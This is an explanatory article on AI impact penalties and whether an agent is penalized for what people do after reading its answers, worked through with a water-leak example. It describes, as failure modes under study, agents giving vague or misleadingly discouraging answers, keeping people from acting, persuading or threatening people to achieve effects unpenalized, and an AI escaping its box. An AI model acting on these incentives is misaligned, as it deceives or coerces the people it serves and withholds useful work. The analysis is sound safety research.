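# Counting human reactions to an agent's outputs as the agent's impact

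## Impact penalties and the people who act on an agent's answers

An impact penalty subtracts from an AI agent's score in proportion to how far the agent changes the world from a baseline, the course of events used for comparison. An agent here is any AI system that picks actions to raise a numerical score, whether it steers a robot or only writes replies. Designers use the penalty to prevent side effects, which are changes the task does not require. A standard example is a robot that breaks a vase standing in its shortest path across the room.

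Most research on impact penalties deals with agents that push objects around in small simulated worlds. An agent that answers questions has nearly all its effects through people who read the answers and then act differently than they otherwise would have. The penalty's designer has to decide whether to count these reactions as the agent's impact. Counting them rewards useless answers, and leaving them out lets the agent cause large changes through people without being penalized.

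### Why penalise side effects in general

A designer can subtract points for breaking a vase, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and no designer can expect to think of every such case. If the score covers only the box the robot should move, everything else has a value of zero, so the agent will wreck any of it for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected unrequested changes to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a city partly reflects what people want. A general remedy might carry over from one task to the next, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing.

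The list also grows with the agent's power. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of filtering spam from one email account, which a powerful enough AI could do by shutting down the internet. A designer can add a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then one against making them unhappy, with no obvious place to stop. Arbital's *Low impact*, a 2016 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that a blacklist of forbidden effects doesn't cover effects that the AI becomes able to cause only later. Yudkowsky hoped that "few side effects" would be a simpler notion than "no bad side effects", since the second requires someone to specify what is bad.

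That hope has weakened. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led several of the later papers, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a measure of impact which ignores human values is probably not useful. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, the harm depends on whether anyone needed that particular water. She still saw a point in keeping the penalty as a separate part of the score, because people could then inspect it more easily. On this view, a general penalty spares the designer much of the list but still requires some judgement about which changes matter, such as whether a repair crew digging up a road counts as a side effect.

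### The formula

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's total score as

U = u − μR

The function u is the active goal, such as curing a cancer or filtering spam. The penalty function R measures how far the world departs from the baseline. The number μ (mu) sets how many points of u it takes to offset one unit of change. The agent chooses whatever gives the highest U.

The formula doesn't specify how to measure R. In one of their proposals, the designer describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates the probability of each combination of values if it runs and if it does not, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination. Later researchers measured other things but kept the same form. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers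 to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) sorts most proposals by their baseline, their measure of deviation from it, and their scale, which is μ written with a different letter.

Armstrong and Levinstein require u, the score for the active goal, to be bounded, while R has no upper limit. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1, μ is 0.5, and doing nothing scores 0 with no penalty. If an action's R is above 2, its penalty is more than one point, so the action is worse than doing nothing however well it achieves the goal. If u were unbounded, an agent that earned a point for every paperclip could offset the penalty for any amount of change by making more paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein also want scores near the maximum to be fairly easy to reach, so that the agent has little to gain from extreme measures.

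A designer could instead forbid certain changes outright. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they prefer a penalty. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and a strict ban on irreversible changes would stop it however much anyone wanted the omelette. Under a penalty, the agent would still break the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty, but it would not walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

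All this depends on a good value of μ. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to use the obvious procedure of starting with μ so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to act. The designer might take a million steps with no effect, and the next might skip past useful behaviour into dangerous behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty of this type and adjusts its weight while the agent is running, using a statistical method with guarantees about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

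### Doing nothing as the comparison

The simplest baseline is the world as it stood when the agent started. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) note in *Conservative Agency* that this baseline can penalise the agent for changes it had no part in, such as a clock's hands moving. Most designers therefore compare the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, and they need to choose an action that counts as doing nothing.

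The null action is doing nothing. For a robot, it can mean standing still. For an agent that writes, Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest an empty string of text. But doing nothing can cause harm. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it, and a car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing.

The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in had the agent never acted. In a step-based simulation, this is the state after t steps in which the agent takes only the null action. For example, an agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.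 Krakovna and colleagues ran this case as a 20-step simulation with a reward of 50 for the rescue, and the agent put the vase back under most of the deviation measures they tried.

Armstrong and Levinstein use a slightly different baseline: they compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world possible, they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent's presence can influence its surroundings even if the agent never does anything. The difference between the baselines could matter for an agent that gives advice, because a company that has installed an adviser may put off decisions while it waits for an answer.

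Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive to put the vase back. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing from the current step on, given its actions so far. Once the vase is safe, the baseline includes a safe vase, so breaking it would incur a new penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the drawback with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. From then on, the baseline includes the open door and whatever the wind knocks over inside the house, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door behind it.

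The stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects unless the designer adds an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of later events in which the agent does nothing further. If an agent drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the fall. A penalty with rollouts compares two forecasts at the moment of the drop, one in which the agent let go and one in which it did not, and counts the difference against the agent immediately.

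These penalties can be large. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. They measure impact by attainable utility, which is how well the agent could achieve a given goal if it tried. Here the goal is to stay switched on. If the comparison looks only one step ahead, the penalty for disabling the switch is just 1, because the agent could still disable it at the next step if it waited. If the comparison is with the actual shutdown, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each later step relative to the one before. With their default γ of 0.996, the penalty is 250.

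Rollouts do not solve the case of the door, because the agent is penalized for the predicted breaking of the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended returning to the initial inaction baseline and relying on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing its own work. A year later, on AXRP, Krakovna said she had no good answer about which baseline is right.

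### People in the early work

The first proposal already set people's reactions aside. In Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), one AI earns points for making paperclips, up to a limit of a thousand. Its only action is to write the code of a second AI, which then works in an open factory. A random event has a small chance of erasing the code before it arrives, and impact is the difference between the world where the code arrives and the world where it does not. Armstrong acknowledged that the model ignores the long-term social impact of successfully deploying such a system. He suggested that committing to a million different experiments might make any single run matter less to society, and he expected the problem to be serious only for the first few runs.

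The problem comes up again in the paper with Levinstein, which is dated 2015 although later authors cite it as 2017. The paper says that even the bare fact that the AI had done something might be reported and discussed, and might then affect economic policy or the development of AI. In that case no value of μ would be safe, since the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. Yudkowsky's article gives a more everyday example, in which an agent paints every car pink and the people who asked for this naturally want the owners to notice.

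Between 2018 and 2020, researchers followed with formal definitions of baselines and deviation measures that were precise enough to program. They tested these in grid worlds, simulations about as complicated as a simple board game. A few of the grid worlds include people, such as one who waits at the end of a conveyor belt to eat sushi and another who paces back and forth in the agent's way, but none of them reads anything the agent has written. Turner and colleagues say the stepwise baseline is meant to account for the responses of other agents, such as humans, but their experiments did not include anyone acting on advice.

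The terms "clinginess" and "scapegoating" have since come into use for two things that can go wrong. Clinginess is an agent's incentive to stop other people from causing changes that count against it. Scapegoating is its incentive to have other people cause changes that don't count against it.

### The leak example

We can compare the rules numerically with an invented example. A water company asks an agent to locate a leaking pipe under a city. The company scores the agent on the accuracy of its answers over a year, and this question is the first of many. The agent can send one of five messages.

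| Message | What the agent sends | Score (u) | Change caused directly | Change caused through people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | A vague answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Plain | The correct location | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Discouraging | The correct location, with an exaggerated warning against digging | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Campaigning | The correct location, with a campaign to dig up the whole city and lay sensors | 1.5 | 0.1 | 100 |

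The company wants the plain message. Its 10 units of change are the crew opening the road, the diverted traffic and the new length of pipe, all part of the repair the company needed the answer for. The discouraging message gets the same score, because the score depends only on whether the location is right, but it leads the company to leave the ground mostly alone. The campaigning message leads to a higher total score than either, because sensors under every street would make the rest of the year's questions easier to answer.

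The null action is to send no message. The message is the agent's first action, so the two inaction baselines are the same here. In both, the agent sends nothing and the pipe keeps leaking. The digging would start days or weeks after the message, so the figures in the last column are forecasts of the kind a rollout produces.

With μ at 0.15, the agent loses 0.15 points for each unit of change. Every message except silence causes 0.1 units of direct change, and the resulting penalty of 0.015 points is tiny compared with the scores. Each message has two numbers for the change it causes, one for what the agent does itself and one for what people do because of the message. R includes the first number on any reading of the formula. The question is whether it also includes the second.

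## Counting people's reactions: useless answers and pressure towards inaction

Suppose R includes both numbers, so that the agent is penalized for the open road and the diverted traffic as if it had dug the hole itself. One clear advantage is that the agent then has little to gain from talking people into drastic projects. In the leak example, with μ at 0.15, the agent gains 1.5 points from the campaigning message but loses about 15. But the agent is also penalized for the repair, which was the company's reason for asking.

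### The argument that no penalty is safe

Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that low impact is compatible with any visible success. Their argument starts from the premise that people report and discuss whatever an AI visibly does. A capable agent can predict some of this reaction before it acts, so every visible output may have a large penalty, even if its content is harmless. Any penalty weight μ low enough to let the agent speak may then be too low to restrain it.

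The first premise is hard to deny for an agent that gives advice, since advice is little use if nobody acts on it. One measure Armstrong and Levinstein propose makes the problem worse. On this measure, an AI has low impact if someone examining the world fifty years later could not tell whether it had ever run. They compare such an AI to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had little effect on history. An answer recorded in newspapers or council minutes would do badly on this measure, whatever its content.

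The second premise, that the agent can foresee the reactions, matters because the penalty depends on probabilities that the agent estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI making breakfast on election day for a fickle voter, who then votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins the election as a result. The effect is large, but they don't want it to count as high impact, because the vote was so close that many small events could have swung it. Many reactions to an answer are equally unpredictable, but a water company that learns where its pipe leaks will almost certainly dig there.

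A commenter called wedrifid described a longer chain of consequences in the discussion below Armstrong's 2012 post. Researchers ask an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and the AI may answer only yes or no. The AI works out that a "yes" would amount to proving a theorem, which would lead to a new understanding of some applied physics and then to a new technology for producing energy. The one-word answer therefore gets an enormous penalty. A less capable AI would give the same answer with almost no penalty, because it would not predict what people would do with it.

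The third premise, that every visible output has a large penalty, is the weakest. People react partly to the fact that an AI has answered and partly to the answer's content. The first kind of reaction depends on novelty, and in *The mathematics of reduced impact* Armstrong expected it to fade once such systems were in general use. Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. People could then still see effects of its decisions but not of its mere existence.

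Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest making a message less conspicuous by putting a second speaker in the box, such as a person or a simple chatbot, who replies if the AI never starts. A coherent message then no longer shows that the AI ran. But the AI gets its lowest penalty by imitating the second speaker perfectly, and the company could have asked that speaker directly. To get more than an imitation, they exempt part of the answer's effects from the penalty, which creates other problems.

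### Saying less, or keeping people from acting

The simpler way for an agent to reduce a penalty for reactions is to give people less to react to, and the imitation is an example of this. An agent can also answer vaguely, or tell people only what they would have found out anyway. Such answers waste money but pose little danger.

The agent can also give a full answer and then keep people from acting on it. In an extreme case from Yudkowsky's article on low impact, an AI edits its programmers' minds so that they do whatever they would have done if it had received its task and then done nothing. Yudkowsky also worries that the AI with the pink cars might obscure people's vision so that they cannot notice the colour. An AI that cures cancer might kill a corresponding number of people to keep the world's death rate unchanged. An agent that writes messages to a water company can do none of this,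 but it has the same incentive. Preventing a reaction lowers its penalty as long as doing so causes less change than the reaction would have.

This incentive is the clinginess mentioned earlier. Alexander Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, thought it arises partly because impact measures treat people as objects. Such a measure counts a repair crew that reads a message and decides to dig the same way as a machine the agent has switched on.

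How clingy the agent is depends on the baseline. Comparing outcomes with the starting state would also penalize the agent for roadworks that the company planned months ago. An inaction baseline excludes the roadworks but still counts whatever people do because of the agent's message, so the agent still has an incentive to prevent those reactions.

### The leak example with reactions counted

When R is the direct change plus the change caused through people, and μ is 0.15, the five messages score as follows.

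| Message | Score (u) | Total change (R) | Penalty (μR) | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| Plain | 1 | 10.1 | 1.515 | −0.515 |
| Discouraging | 1 | 1.1 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| Campaigning | 1.5 | 100.1 | 15.015 | −13.515 |

The agent would rather say nothing than send the plain message. It prefers the discouraging message to everything else, because that message gives the correct location and leads to almost no digging.

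Adjusting μ cannot fix this. The discouraging message totals 1 − 1.1μ and the plain message totals 1 − 10.1μ. The discouraging message therefore scores 9μ higher, so the agent never sends the plain message at any positive μ. If μ is below about 0.005, the campaigning message scores higher than both.

The company could try to fix the score instead by giving extra points when someone repairs the pipe. At a μ of 0.15, the bonus would have to be more than 1.35 points to outweigh the penalty on the digging. The agent would then earn points for getting a crew to dig, so it would have a reason to overstate the case for the repair. The company would also need to know in advance which reaction it wanted, which is easy enough for a leak but much harder for a question like whether to replace the whole network.

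Suppose the company bars the discouraging message, perhaps by having an engineer check every warning for exaggeration. The agent's choice then depends on μ.

| Value of μ | Message the agent sends |
|---|---|
| Above 0.182 | Silence |
| 0.089 to 0.182 | Vague |
| 0.006 to 0.089 | Plain |
| Below 0.006 | Campaigning |

At 0.15 the agent sends the vague message, and at 0.2 it sends nothing. The plain message now wins over a range whose upper end is about sixteen times its lower end. The company could probably find that range if it knew the figures in the table, but in practice it would have to guess them. A guess that is too low leads to a campaign to dig up the city.

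The example so far leaves out Armstrong and Levinstein's main worry, that people will react to the mere fact that an AI has answered. Suppose no water company has ever consulted an AI before, and the publicity adds 1,000 units of change to every message except silence. The plain message then beats silence only if μ is below about 0.001. But the campaigning message beats silence once μ is below about 0.0014, and at such low values it also beats the plain message. As the company lowers μ, the agent therefore goes directly from silence to campaigning, even if the discouraging message is available.

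This confirms that their conclusion can hold, but only with a lot of publicity. With the discouraging message barred, the range for the plain message disappears only when publicity adds about 170 units, or 17 times the change the repair itself causes. That much publicity seems plausible for the first system of its kind, but not for one that answers a company's questions every week. For the weekly adviser, the more serious problem is the discouraging message, which beats the plain one at any level of publicity.

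### Whether keeping people from acting is itself a large effect

In an online discussion of one of Turner's proposals, Victoria Krakovna questioned whether counting reactions would lead an agent to freeze people in place, since putting people in stasis is itself quite a large effect. She said such a penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence on people, which she thought would be good. The campaigning message supports her point, because its heavy penalty comes entirely from the agent's influence on the company.

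Turner replied that he didn't know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to offset its own work. He considered a measure that compares each change in the world with the changes expected at that moment if the agent had done nothing. This might prevent both manipulation and stasis, but it would also tie the world to one particular history, which he called a different kind of clinginess. Krakovna saw a similar difficulty with an agent that deflects an asteroid. Everything the rescued people go on to do departs from the baseline, so the agent has an incentive to undo the rescue.

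Krakovna's objection works against crude coercion but not against discouragement, which is the easiest method for an agent that can only write. If the agent locked a repair crew in its depot, the crew would miss all its other jobs, which is a large change under an inaction baseline. If the agent only talks the crew out of digging at one spot, the crew spends the week as it would have without any message, so the discouraging message has a total change of only 1.1 units.

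### Whether a large penalty leads to large interventions

Yudkowsky raised a different worry in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He expected an AI with a large penalty to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the side effects of its own existence and force the world back towards the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought giving an AI a huge penalty over the whole world was an obvious way to build something that exerts a lot of power.

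Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but rejected this criticism. Because the score for the goal is bounded, the AI will do nothing rather than accept a penalty larger than the goal is worth. The designer therefore needs a measure that reliably penalizes massive nanotechnology by at least that much and penalizes some useful action by less than the action earns.

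The same reasoning limits the agent in the leak example. No message gets more than 1.5 points, so at a μ of 0.15 the agent will never send one that it expects to cause more than 10 units of change. This rules out the campaign and any scheme for controlling what the whole city does. It doesn't rule out the discouraging message, because the limit applies only to changes that are large according to the measure.

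Yudkowsky answered with a story about an involuntary human reaction. An AI answers "YES" to a question about a computer program, and seeing the word makes the reader sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the AI realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes when it acts. A sneeze hardly changes the probability of a hurricane, because countless other chance events affect the weather just as much.

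Christiano's reply deals with sneezes but not with reactions that a good forecaster can predict, such as the new energy technology in wedrifid's example. Armstrong gave an example of a predictable reaction, in which a company that makes safe AI publishes its first test results just before selling its shares to the public. If the AI can predict that its output will move the Dow Jones share index, it will produce no output. Armstrong wanted the AI to be useful as well as safe, so he proposed measuring quantities too chaotic for the AI to predict unless it did something drastic. That might work for share prices, but it would be difficult to arrange for a repair, because the company asks its question so that a predictable repair can follow.

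All of this assumes that silence has no effects, but in practice it does. If the AI says nothing, the water company's pipe keeps leaking. Wedrifid noted that refusing to answer could have a larger effect than saying yes, since a refusal would show the researchers how significant the answer was. Turner thought that if an agent did nothing, people would probably conclude that the design had failed and try another one. In Armstrong's 2012 model, a random event can erase the AI's output, so people who receive nothing can't tell whether the AI chose to stay silent, and the model counts its silence as no change.

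### Two experiments with penalties

Two experiments from 2026 show how penalties in general affect language models, but neither penalizes an agent for what people do in response to its output.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, studied penalties in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. They trained the language model Qwen3-30B on miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems with computer-checkable proofs. Under one of the five scoring methods they compared, the model lost points for every proof step that produced an error and gained none for progress or a finished proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because the easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap".

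With a reward for progress added to the same penalty, two of the three runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. No run collapsed under any of the three scoring methods without a penalty. Three runs per method are too few for the exact success rates to mean much, but the penalty on its own failed every time.

This case is more extreme than the leak example because the agent's utility is only the penalty, U = −μR, so doing nothing is best at any positive μ. In the leak example, the water company's agent also earns points for correct answers, so if it is barred from sending the discouraging message, it stays silent only when μ is above 0.182.

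Li and Shi had better results when they combined the penalty with a reward for completing the task. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tasks that required typing commands into a real computer system, and penalised destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. Over five runs, it averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on the outcome. The model with the penalty did not become passive. It took about 13 productive actions per attempt, while the other took about 4. Both models completed only around a tenth of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty affects a model that usually succeeds.

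The penalty worked here because the model could complete its tasks without destructive commands. Li and Shi got a different result with simulated airline customer service, where they penalised the model for breaking general rules, such as confirming before carrying out an operation. These rules had little to do with what the task rewarded, and the model soon stopped carrying out risky operations at all. This did not happen with rules that helped with the task, such as looking up a reservation before changing it. A penalty on human reactions looks more like the general rules that failed, because digging up the road, the largest part of the plain message's penalty, is also the purpose of the question.

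In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty on agents that do each other favours. Two AI agents play software engineers working on separate tasks in a shared collection of code. One needs a change to a file the other owns and is supposed to ask a reviewer, who has stopped responding. The owner can do its colleague a favour by making the change without review. In the tasks that tested the penalty, the obvious change breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful change helps the colleague and breaks nothing.

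The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, earned 10 points for each test that their own work passed. In the penalty condition, both agents also lost 10 points for each of the absent teams' tests that failed. Choudhury and colleagues described the scoring in the instructions and showed the agents a running record of their losses, but did not train the models on these scores.

The penalty reduced the share of favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of tasks with any favour from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the colleague's success rate fell by the same amount. Each condition had 200 tasks, so the agents did 155 favours without the penalty, 68 of them harmful, and 141 with it, 34 of them harmful. Harmless favours therefore rose from 87 to 107. In many cases the agents seem to have found a safer way to help, such as adding a separate setting for the colleague's service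 instead of changing the one that everyone used.

Some useful help did disappear. In one task without the penalty, the owner made one service keep its logs for longer and left the default for the other services alone, which harmed nobody. In the matched task with the penalty, the owner endorsed the same proposal but didn't make the change, and its colleague kept asking the absent reviewer to approve it. This resembles the discouraging message in the leak example, because the owner said something helpful and the work did not get done.

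Part of this penalty comes close to counting reactions, because the agent that asks for a change loses points for damage that the owner causes after reading its message. Direct requests to the owner fell from 51% of tasks to 42%, as one would expect if asking had become risky. But the owner is another AI, and requests also fell to 45% when the agents lost no points and only received reports on what they had broken.

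Those reports identified the exact change that had caused each failure. With them, the agents did favours in 87% of tasks. Of these favours, 36 (20.7%) were harmful and 138 were harmless, so the reports prevented almost as much harm as the penalty did, while the agents gave more useful help.

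## Leaving people's reactions out: large effects achieved through humans

The other option is to leave people's reactions out of R, so that the agent is penalized only for what it does itself. The water company's agent would then be penalized for the 0.1 units of change from sending a message, but not for the digging. To apply such a rule in general, a designer needs a way to tell the agent's own effects from everyone else's.

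Alexander Turner worked on this problem in 2018. He had designed a penalty called whitelisting, which applied to every change to an object unless the change was on a permitted list. He then realized that the agent would be clingy, because it would also be penalized for changes that people made.

He illustrated the difficulty with a small forest fire in California. Someone might light it, persuade another person to light it, or predictably provoke another person into lighting it without meaning to. They might also start a longer chain of events that ends with someone else deciding to light it, or do something trivial that leads to a fire through a butterfly effect. In every case the fire happens only if they act. A simple comparison with inaction therefore makes them equally responsible each time, although most people would blame the arsonist more than the person who said something careless.

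### A game between a human and a machine

Turner modelled the problem as a game with two players, a human H and a machine M. H can stand for everybody except the machine. On each turn both players choose an action, and each can see what the other did on earlier turns. Doing nothing is always allowed.

A player's policy, written π_H or π_M, is its full rule for choosing actions. The function effects(π_H, π_M) gives the set of immediate and long-term side effects that occur if H follows π_H and M follows π_M. A superscript shows how many turns a player follows its policy before it stops acting. Under π_M^t, M follows π_M for the first t turns and then does nothing, so under π_M^0 it never acts.

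In the simplest version of the game, each player moves once. M pays for

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H, π_M^0)

The subtraction removes every effect that would also have occurred if M had done nothing, which is the initial inaction baseline. This isolates M's effects here because H moves at the same time as M and can't react to it.

This one-choice formula goes wrong once H can react. In Turner's example, M pushes a vase to the left, which makes it possible for H to break it, and H then decides to do so. The vase would still be whole if M had done nothing, so the formula penalizes M for the breakage even though H chose it.

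Turner's next version covers repeated turns on which the available actions and their effects never change, as with a row of buttons that both players can keep pressing. H might press different buttons after seeing what M presses, and Turner wanted H to be free to do that without M paying for it. In his baseline, H acts as if it had watched M carry out its policy, while M actually does nothing:

effects(π_H, π_M) − effects(π_H | π_M, π_M^0)

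Here π_H | π_M stands for the actions H would choose after seeing M follow π_M. If M's actions lead H to press a button that breaks a window, H also presses that button in the baseline, so the broken window cancels out.

This repeated-choice formula already covers most of what an agent does by sending text. For example, a repair crew can dig at the right spot whether or not anyone has told it where the leak is. In the baseline, the crew digs there without receiving the message, so the digging cancels out too.

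The vase case is harder because M's push changes what H can do. In the baseline, H makes the movements that would break a vase on the left, but the vase is still in its old place, so nothing breaks. The breakage therefore counts as M's impact again.

### The general formula

For the general case, Turner looked at M's actions one turn at a time. At each turn t, M simulates what would follow if it acted up to and including that turn and then stopped, and what would follow if it stopped one turn earlier. The difference between the simulations is what M's action on turn t adds. One way to write this is

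effects(π_H^t, π_M^t) − effects(π_H^t, π_M^(t−1))

with M paying for every effect that shows up in this difference on any turn. H also stops after turn t in both simulations, though the simulations themselves run on to catch later physical effects. On turn t itself, H does the same thing in both, because it has seen only the earlier turns.

Suppose M pushes the vase on turn 1 and H breaks it on turn 2. In the comparison for turn 1, H does nothing afterward, so the simulations differ only in where the vase stands, and M is penalized at most for moving it. In the comparison for turn 2, the vase is on the left in both simulations and H breaks it in both, so the breakage adds nothing to M's penalty.

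Turner then noticed that M could pay for things that never happen. If M pushes a vase off a table and catches it on the next turn, nothing breaks. But in the simulation where M stops after the push, nobody catches the vase, and M pays for a broken one. Turner's correction was to keep only those effects that also occur, at the same moment, when both players carry out their full policies:

effects(π_H, π_M) ∩ ⋃ₜ [effects(π_H^t, π_M^t) − effects(π_H^t, π_M^(t−1))]

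The symbol ⋃ₜ collects the differences from all the turns, and ∩ keeps only what they share with the actual outcome. The caught vase never breaks in the actual outcome, so M gets no penalty for it. Turner's two simpler formulas are special cases of this one.

Because the effects have to match exactly, M also has trouble avoiding the penalty for damage it causes just before an inevitable disaster. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, M escapes the penalty for the destruction it causes only if it hits the same objects in the same way and at the same time as the asteroid would have.

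### What the formula takes for granted

Turner assumed that M can identify every relevant agent around it. He thought this would be hard to guarantee and saw no way around it. If M mistakes a person for an object, that person's choices count as M's effects again. Krakovna suggested extending the treatment of H to any part of the environment that reacts to M, so an automatic valve would get the same exemption as a repair crew.

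M must also reason soundly about what every agent would do in situations that never arise. This is awkward because the repeated-choice baseline has H responding to something M never did. If H's behaviour follows strictly from what it observes, a world where H responds this way may be logically impossible, and Turner had no theory of how to reason about such a world.

Third, he assumes that M is all-knowing and predicts both people and physical consequences perfectly. He mentions that a less capable M might instead compare how likely a side effect is with and without its action, but leaves that for later work.

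Research on causality has since produced a more formal version of the split Turner wanted. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect that travels through a chosen group of other agents. In general, this part cannot be determined from data about how a system behaves, but the paper shows that it can be under an extra assumption about the system's randomness, called noise monotonicity. The paper's results also indicate that much of an action's effect often comes from how other agents behave, so a rule that ignores this part could miss most of what an agent causes.

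*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proves a theorem that splits the total effect of an action into a part that travels only through agents and a part that depends on changes in the state of the world. In the leak example, the plain message has a total effect of 10.1 units. If people act as though they had read the message but the agent never sends it, the part that travels through people is 10 units. If the crew then keeps digging and only the message is removed, the world changes by −0.1 units. The theorem subtracts the second number from the first, so the total is 10 − (−0.1) = 10.1.

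The same calculation is less helpful for the vase. If H acts as though M had pushed the vase but M hasn't, nothing breaks, so the part of the effect that goes through H alone is 0. Removing M's push while H makes the same movements means one fewer broken vase, or −1. The total is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the whole breakage counts as a change in the state of the world. Turner's repeated-choice formula gives the same answer, while his general formula assigns the breakage to H. The vase breaks only if M pushes it and H decides to break it, so the physical facts don't determine how much of the breakage to attribute to M. Turner suspected that a better rule might use something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result among its contributors.

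### Scapegoating

Under the general formula, M is not penalized for what H chooses to do, so it has no reason to stop H from breaking vases unless a broken vase would interfere with M's own plans. But if M wants a vase broken, it has an incentive, called scapegoating, to get H to break it and so avoid the penalty.

Turner described two ways for M to exploit it. If M can affect H only through moves in the game, M can threaten H with something bad enough to make H carry out M's plan. If M can also reach H directly, as any system in the real world can, M can coerce H more directly. Threats fail only if H doesn't care what happens and M knows this, and people do care.

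M doesn't need threats if persuasion works. In the forest fire example, the formula penalizes M for lighting the fire, but not for persuading someone else to light it or accidentally provoking them into it. It leaves out effects that come about through someone else's choice, whether or not M intended them.

The assumption that M is all-knowing makes this worse. If M can predict exactly how H will respond to each possible message, then M chooses what H does by choosing which message to send. H still formally makes a decision, but M can use that decision as reliably as it would use a tool.

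The correction for the caught vase allows another kind of scapegoating. If M pushes a vase off the table knowing that H will catch it, the vase never breaks and M is not penalized for the risk. M can leave any amount of cleaning up to other people, as long as they do it in time.

Turner concluded that an M with good goals would stay well behaved under his formula, while an M with bad goals would remain basically as dangerous as before. This is a serious failure by his own standard, because he thought impact penalties were useful mainly in case researchers fail to give an AI the right goals.

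Turner saw the result as a trade-off between two assumptions. If a designer holds M responsible for everything that follows from its actions, M has a reason to take away other people's freedom to act. Treating people's choices as their own removes that reason, but the designer then has to assume that M can't corrupt those choices. Turner doubted that anyone could avoid this trade-off without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. Such a judgment is needed, for instance, to distinguish a decision made at gunpoint from an ordinary one.

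Krakovna agreed that an incentive to work through people could be very bad, but she described the trade-off differently. The initial inaction baseline can reward the agent for undoing its own work, as with the rescued vase, but it penalizes manipulation, which the stepwise baseline does not. She wondered whether some combination of the two could avoid both problems.

Later in 2018, Turner wrote that a good impact measure should, among other things, avoid both clinginess and scapegoating. By then he thought any penalty based on the state of the world would force a designer to choose between them.

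### The leak example with reactions left out

If R includes only the change the agent causes directly, every message except silence has an R of 0.1. With μ at 0.15, the totals are as follows.

| Message | Score (u) | Change counted (R) | Penalty (μR) | Total (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.185 |
| Plain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| Discouraging | 1 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
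| Campaigning | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 1.485 |

The agent sends the campaigning message, which had a total of −13.515 when reactions counted. Adjusting μ doesn't help, because the campaigning and plain messages have the same penalty at every value of μ. The agent sends the campaigning message at any μ below 15 and says nothing above that.

If the agent also had digging machines and laid the sensors itself, those 100 units of change would count as its own, and it would lose 15 points. If it persuades the city to do the same work, it loses 0.015 points, a thousand times less. The penalty would be just as small if the agent refused to answer further questions until the company laid the sensors, which is the kind of threat Turner had in mind.

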